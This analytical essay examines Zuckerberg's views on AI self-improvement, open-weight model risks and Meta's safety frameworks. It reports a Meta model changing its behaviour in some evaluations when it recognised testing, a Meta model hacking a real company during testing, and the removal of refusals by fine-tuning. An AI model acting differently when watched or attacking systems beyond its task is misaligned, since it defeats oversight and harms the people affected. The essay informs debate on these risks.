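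Another bottleneck was that users have to learn what an assistant can do while it learns what they care about, and it can't recall a conversation from two years ago if it didn't exist then. This is a good reason to launch an assistant early, but it matters much less in Patel's scenario, where AI systems do research inside a lab and don't need to learn from the public. Patel also doubted that WhatsApp chats would teach an AI to program. Zuckerberg agreed that people don't write code there, but said Meta's own engineers provided separate feedback on its internal coding tools.

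His best example was Meta's attempt, a few years earlier, to automate the experiments it uses to improve how it ranks ads. The system was meant to look through every experiment that engineers had ever run, see what had worked and propose new ones. Meta found that its staff already had more good ideas than the company could test. Each test needed computing power and hundreds of thousands or millions of users to give a statistically reliable result, so even three and a half billion users were not enough. To be even marginally useful, the AI would have to propose ideas that were, on average, better than the human ideas already being tested.

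Only part of this carries over to AI research. Researchers can test most changes to a language model without showing it to millions of people, so the shortage of users largely disappears. The shortage of computing power remains, and it limits how much faster coding can help. Suppose that coding takes up a share p of research time and AI makes it k times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. Research as a whole then speeds up by:

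1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

In an invented example, coding takes up half of research time and becomes 100 times faster. Research then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or about 2. Even if coding took no time, research would go only twice as fast, because the other half of the time would still be spent waiting for experiments to finish.

But AI may also choose better experiments and so learn more from each one. As its ideas improve, a shortage of computing power holds research back less. If better experiments made the slow half of the invented example go twice as fast, research as a whole would go about four times faster. Zuckerberg left room for this. He expected AI's ideas to become good enough to help "pretty quickly", but was unsure whether they would surpass those of any group of people in "five or 10 years".

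### The forecast about code

Zuckerberg told Patel he guessed that "sometime in the next 12 to 18 months" AI would be writing most of the code "going toward these efforts", meaning the agents Meta was building to advance Llama research. The episode's current title, *AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, is broader than his forecast, which did not cover advertising, Instagram or the rest of Meta's code.

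In another way, his forecast went further than the title. He meant a system that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and writes better code than "the average very good person on the team". He excluded autocomplete, where a programmer starts a section of code and the AI finishes it. Counting AI-written lines would therefore test only part of the forecast.

By the time the 18 months ended on 29 October 2026, Muse had replaced Llama, so the fair test is the code behind Muse. In the August essay that Meta published, Zuckerberg wrote only that engineers were "creating new apps in a fraction of the time" they once needed. The essay doesn't confirm the forecast, because that claim concerns apps rather than model research and he didn't say what share of the code AI wrote. Zuckerberg had not expected such a milestone to decide everything, telling Patel, "I don't know if that's the whole game."

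### More intelligence from each gigawatt

In the same 2025 interview, Patel pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had less computing power than Meta, but its models were arguably competitive with Llama. He asked whether China might win by building power plants and data centres faster. Zuckerberg said the United States would be at "a significant disadvantage" unless it made both easier to build.

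He also thought American limits on chip exports were "clearly working in a way". DeepSeek had to use weakened chips, the only ones Nvidia could legally sell in China, so its engineers spent their time making those chips run efficiently. He believed this was why its models handled only text while Llama 4 also took in images. He said Llama 4 was smaller and about as good on text. He predicted that people would generally prefer it, but within 18 months the best open models were Chinese.

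The DeepSeek example also weakens his argument that physical limits would slow AI's self-improvement. Export controls restricted the chips the company could get, and its engineers responded by getting more out of the ones they had. An AI that was good at the same work could raise efficiency much further without waiting for a new data center.

Zuckerberg accepted this possibility in an August 2026 essay on Meta's website. He still supported the export controls and worried about slow American construction, writing that countries like China were adding more than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity every other week. He gave no source for the figure, which would come to at least 26 gigawatts a year and looks far too high for nuclear power alone. But he no longer relied on slow construction to rule out a runaway. He wrote that a self-improving system working on its own efficiency could in theory "squeeze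 100x or more intelligence out of each gigawatt". It might then outweigh everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computing power.

If one system gets 100 times as much from each gigawatt as everyone else, as Zuckerberg's figure implies, it needs only about 1% of the total power to match all the others combined. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. About 1% of that is 155 megawatts, roughly the size of a data centre Zuckerberg called big in 2024. The delays he described then could help the leader, because rivals with worse software could not quickly build enough data centres to catch up.

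Zuckerberg thought any lab that refused to let its AI spend substantial computing power on improving itself would fall behind, which he saw as a dilemma. He proposed that Meta, other labs and cloud companies build enough capacity to stay competitive at self-improvement but commit "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals. He hoped this would preserve a balance of power, which he considered the basis of safety.

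Dividing up the computing power would not by itself let people keep the majority of the intelligence. If 10% went to self-improving systems 100 times as efficient as today's, and the other 90% ran at today's efficiency, the 10% would do about 11 times as much work as the 90%. People would keep the majority only if labs quickly passed each improvement on to the systems that serve them. Labs would have a reason to wait, though, if even a two-month lead is as valuable as Zuckerberg thought.

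## What dangers did he see in open weights, and do his answers hold?

In 2024, Zuckerberg's test for releasing a model was whether Meta could mitigate the harm it might do. He told Patel that any product can behave badly, and that this is acceptable "as long as you can mitigate it". He was thinking of social media, where Meta had sorted the harmful things people do into 18 or 19 categories and built AI systems to detect them. He expected a similar list for language models over time.

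But Meta can delete a post or improve a filter on its own social networks whenever it likes, which it can't do with weights on somebody else's computer. Patel pointed out that if a model is fine-tuned to refuse certain requests, anyone with the weights can train the refusals away and use the knowledge the model still has. He imagined a model that could look at a user's Petri dish and explain why a smallpox sample had not grown, though he thought the models of 2024 were very far from this and closer to Google search.

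"That's true," Zuckerberg replied. He said most people would use the model as it came, but he agreed it was an issue that some would act in bad faith and "try to strip out all the bad stuff". Although he did not draw this conclusion, the issue is serious by his own test, because Meta cannot claim to have mitigated a harm if others can undo the mitigation.

A developer can account for Patel's objection by attacking its own model before releasing it. OpenAI did this with two open models in 2025. According to the news report *OpenAI takes on Meta by launching free and customisable AI models*, it built "maliciously fine-tuned" versions to simulate biological and cyber threats, and found that they could not reach high levels of capability. Such a test is a much better basis for a release than a refusal rate, but it covers only the attacks OpenAI tried, and a developer cannot recall the weights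 if someone later finds a more effective attack.

### The balance of power

Zuckerberg's main defence of openness was that the alternative could be just as dangerous. He told Patel that he stayed up at night worrying more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", such as a hostile government or a company. When Patel asked whether he meant that it could overthrow the American government, Zuckerberg replied, "Or just cause a lot of mayhem."

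He compared such an actor to a hacker who travels back in time a year or two, knowing every security hole discovered since. That hacker could break into almost any system, and a very intelligent AI might find the same holes by itself. He said society's defence has been open-source software, because many people inspect and fix the code, and then banks, hospitals and governments can all upgrade together. He thought widely available AI would keep systems in check in the same way. Three months later, Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) similarly argued that openness "guards against concentrating power in the hands of a small few".

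The comparison confuses open software with open AI models. A fix to open-source software helps everyone who installs it, whether the AI that found the flaw was open or closed. Models also improve differently from ordinary software. A bank closes the hole in its system by installing a patch, but an attacker can keep using an old model after Meta releases a safer one.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a rough measure of the best closed models' lead in hacking. Defenders who use those models have about half a year to find and fix holes before open models catch up. This fits Zuckerberg's claim that an attacker with a weaker AI will have less success against a system protected by a stronger one. But the lead exists because the strongest models are closed. In 2024 he hoped that open AI would become the leader, which would give attackers and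 defenders the best tools on the same day.

PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, went through a race of this kind in October 2026. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found two critical flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Within five days of the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. The episode supports Zuckerberg's case for open-source software, since one set of fixes could protect sites everywhere. It supports his case for open weights less, because closed models helped find the flaws.

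His best example for open weights is Hugging Face, the company that hosts most downloadable models. In the August 2026 essay that Meta published, he wrote that Hugging Face had relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during a recent security incident. He gave no details, so it is hard to tell whether a closed model would have done as well. But the general point is sound, because no outside company can refuse or cut off access during an attack if the defender holds the weights.

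Neither side of this argument considers a model that attacks without anyone telling it to. CNN reported in August 2026, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that one of Meta's own models had entered a real company's systems. No hostile government or rogue company was involved. Wide access helps against such an attack only if the targets have already used AI to secure their systems, and many small organisations will not have.

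### Does biology work like software?

Patel asked how open models would stop somebody with a bioweapon, and whether the plan was for the rest of the world to develop vaccines very fast. Zuckerberg again used software security as his example. When Patel pressed him, Zuckerberg said, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that", and agreed that it made sense to worry about bioweapons. He offered two partial answers to that worry.

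One of Zuckerberg's answers was to keep certain knowledge out of a model's training. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. They then fine-tuned the models, as an attacker might, on as many as 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. This supports Zuckerberg against Patel's assumption that an attacker could easily put the knowledge back.

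But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. This matters more for the AI agents of 2026, which routinely search for information. The models in the experiment were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering would also hinder Zuckerberg's plans for AI to help cure diseases, because some of the knowledge that helps a drug researcher would also help an attacker.

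His other answer was that good actors would have AI too, and could use it to balance the bad actors and understand the threats. This defence works better for computers, which people can patch in hours, than for human bodies. AI may design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of others. Zuckerberg had argued that physical constraints would slow an intelligence explosion, and they would slow this defence too.

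In his August 2026 essay on Meta's website, he proposed limiting the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he thought easier to control than knowledge, and speeding up the approval of new treatments. Both would help whether or not anyone releases weights. He also noted that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done much damage, perhaps because there is little money in it. Another explanation is that few people have the skill, a barrier that AI might lower. If harmful examples began to emerge, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy". A company can do that with a closed model, but after publishing a model's weights it can change only its next release.

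*Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that people may recognise the risks only after a major misuse, and that the public might then turn against open models altogether. It also cites the International AI Safety Report's prediction that future open releases will probably help even moderately skilled people carry out cyberattacks or biological experiments.

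### The question about lying

Patel asked whether Zuckerberg would be concerned if Llama 4 lied to its developers because it thought they weren't watching, with billions of copies about to be released. Zuckerberg said he mostly saw hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes by mistake, and wondered how anyone would tell them apart from lies. Then he changed the subject to people who use AI to spread misinformation.

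That is a different problem, and one Meta knew well. Zuckerberg said AI can keep up with hate speech fairly easily because "people aren't getting better at being racist". But he said governments that interfere in elections get better each year, so Meta's systems have to improve faster than theirs. He thought they were doing so. He also said he tried to balance "longer-term theoretical risks" against everyday harms that already exist, which he said took up much of the company's time.

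This risk became less theoretical with Muse Spark, the closed model Meta released in April 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says that Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet seen, meaning the model often recognised when it was being tested. Meta checked whether this changed the model's behaviour and found that it did in 3 of 20 evaluations. It said none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch. Recognising a test is not lying, but if a model acts differently when it recognises one, the pre-release checks that Zuckerberg's approach depends on reveal less about how it will behave elsewhere.

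### Meta's written limits

In February 2025, ten months after the first interview, Meta put its limits in writing in its *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025). A model poses "critical" risk if a particular attack would not happen without it, and Meta promised to stop developing such a model if it could not reduce the danger. A model poses "high" risk if it makes such an attack significantly easier, and Meta promised not to release it until it had lowered the risk to "moderate". The attacks included a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company and weapons work by small groups with little or moderate skill.

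Meta's framework was more specific than anything Zuckerberg had told Patel, but it left much to judgement. Meta wrote that the science of testing was not robust enough for firm numbers, so senior managers would decide. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, criticised it for giving "No details on risk assessment". The framework also covered only outcomes that nobody could achieve "with existing tools and resources". Taken literally, this limit would make the next dangerous model easier to approve each time anyone released one.

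Meta published a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April 2026, the day Muse Spark came out. It closes that loophole by comparing each model with a world that has no general-purpose AI, and it adds loss of control as a third kind of risk. For open weights, it requires testers to consider attackers who can keep training the model, which was Patel's objection in 2024. The action for high risk is now "deploy with mitigations" instead of "do not release", but the old version already allowed release once Meta had reduced the risk.

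There are now some numbers. On simple hacking challenges, Meta gives a model ten attempts at each and counts a success if any attempt works. A model that succeeds on 75% of the challenges in any category counts as high risk until it has taken harder tests. If a model has the same chance p of solving each challenge on each attempt, it reaches the limit when:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.75, so p ≈ 0.13

A model that solves a challenge about one time in eight would therefore trigger the harder tests, which is a cautious rule. The example for biology is much looser. A model whose risk is above moderate should respond safely to at least 80% of dangerous requests, but the minimum falls to 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around its safeguards. It could fail more than half the time under attack and still pass, although Meta says it may set higher thresholds for riskier models.

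Biology was also the reason Alexandr Wang gave for keeping Muse Spark closed. telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* quotes him telling Bloomberg that the model "triggered some high risk areas" during training, with biology the main concern. This makes safety a more plausible motive than the timing of Meta's releases alone would suggest. Zuckerberg had told Patel that he would hold back weights for a reason like this. Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta wanted to check for new safety risks before opening versions of its new models, and also to keep some pieces proprietary.

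Six months later, Meta released the weights of a later version as Muse Spark Open. Meta reported that, after the extra safety training, the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". In the announcement, Meta gave this framework another new name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the thresholds it applied may not be the April ones. Meta published detailed results with the model and promised a full evaluation report "soon", so people could download the weights before they could read the full case for releasing them.

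Safety training is the kind of mitigation that Patel said outsiders could remove. On the day of the release, PyTorch announced tools for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open, which make ordinary customisation easier but could also help someone with bad intentions. The safety case therefore depends on how hard Meta's testers tried to retrain the model and whether the dangerous knowledge was still there to recover, neither of which a refusal rate measures.

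Supporters of the release can fairly reply that stronger Chinese models were already available to download, so an attacker gained little from Muse Spark Open, while American developers gained a model from a company they could hold to account. This is a better argument for releasing this particular model than for open weights in general, because it would not apply if Meta released the strongest model in the world.

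### Values and hidden flaws in foreign models

In the 2025 interview, Zuckerberg gave another reason to want good American open models. He told Patel that French speakers who tried an early translated version of Llama said it sounded like an American who had learned French. Its grammar was fine, but its way of thinking seemed slightly American. He said some Chinese models Meta had tested also had certain values built in, and that a light fine-tune would not change them.

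He also worried that a model with ties to a foreign government might write software with hidden weaknesses that the government's intelligence services could exploit later. He did not say that Meta had found a case. Any developer could build a model that does this, but a foreign government may be harder to investigate or sue.

This affects distillation, because a smaller model can pick up unwanted traits from the larger model it is trained to imitate. Zuckerberg said Meta had found in its research that distilling general language was "quite fraught". He thought distillation was much safer in domains where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and code, if developers also ran security filters and had experts look for bad behaviour afterwards. He doubted that a foreign model would corrupt anyone by solving a maths problem "in a devious way".

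Zuckerberg's answer is stronger for mathematics than for code. A proof checker can confirm that every step of a proof follows. Tests of a program usually confirm that it does what the programmer wanted, but a program can pass them all and still let an intruder in. His own example of a planted weakness is a flaw of this kind. Catching such flaws therefore depends mostly on the filters and expert reviews, which can miss one that somebody has hidden carefully.

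### Competing agents and the risk of losing control

By August 2026, Zuckerberg's answer to nearly every AI risk, including the risk that people lose control of AI, was a balance of power. In the essay, published by Meta, he argued that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict. He wanted as many people and businesses as possible to have agents aligned with their own goals. These agents would compete and check one another, and several leading labs with different values would add a further check. He thought the most dangerous course was for labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

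He asked readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had such a lawyer, justice would be fairer than it is now. The example works because a court hears both sides before a judge decides. But someone who releases a pathogen need not wait for a response, and one successful attack can do great harm even if thousands of agents oppose it.

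Zuckerberg also had an unusual view of alignment. He wrote that people will not trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it works against them, and that if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, then "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". But wide use shows only that people trust their agents, and a system that behaves well only when watched could earn that trust without deserving it. An agent that serves its owner is also dangerous if the owner wants to hurt people. Zuckerberg allowed for "important legal and safety boundaries", but with open weights the owner may be able to remove them.

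His proposals for government depend less on this theory. He wanted leading labs to give the government checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, and to send engineers to help secure critical systems. The government could then prepare without delaying the public release. He opposed a rigid review process and warned that even a month's delay could put American leadership at risk, though he accepted that labs might take longer when they were far enough ahead. Sharing checkpoints is a sensible way to give defenders a head start. But testing a checkpoint may not reveal everything the finished model can do, so the government would still need to test the final version.

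The essay's last safeguard was Meta's board. Zuckerberg wrote that nobody, himself included, should be the "sole decision-maker", so he promised the independent directors a say over releases. Under the April framework, either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk can approve a model, and the chief AI officer, Wang, also leads the lab that builds it. Involving the directors would be an improvement if they were willing to refuse Zuckerberg. But he acknowledged in the same passage that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", which gives him a great deal of influence over who sits on the board. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open two months after the essay does not mention a review by the directors.
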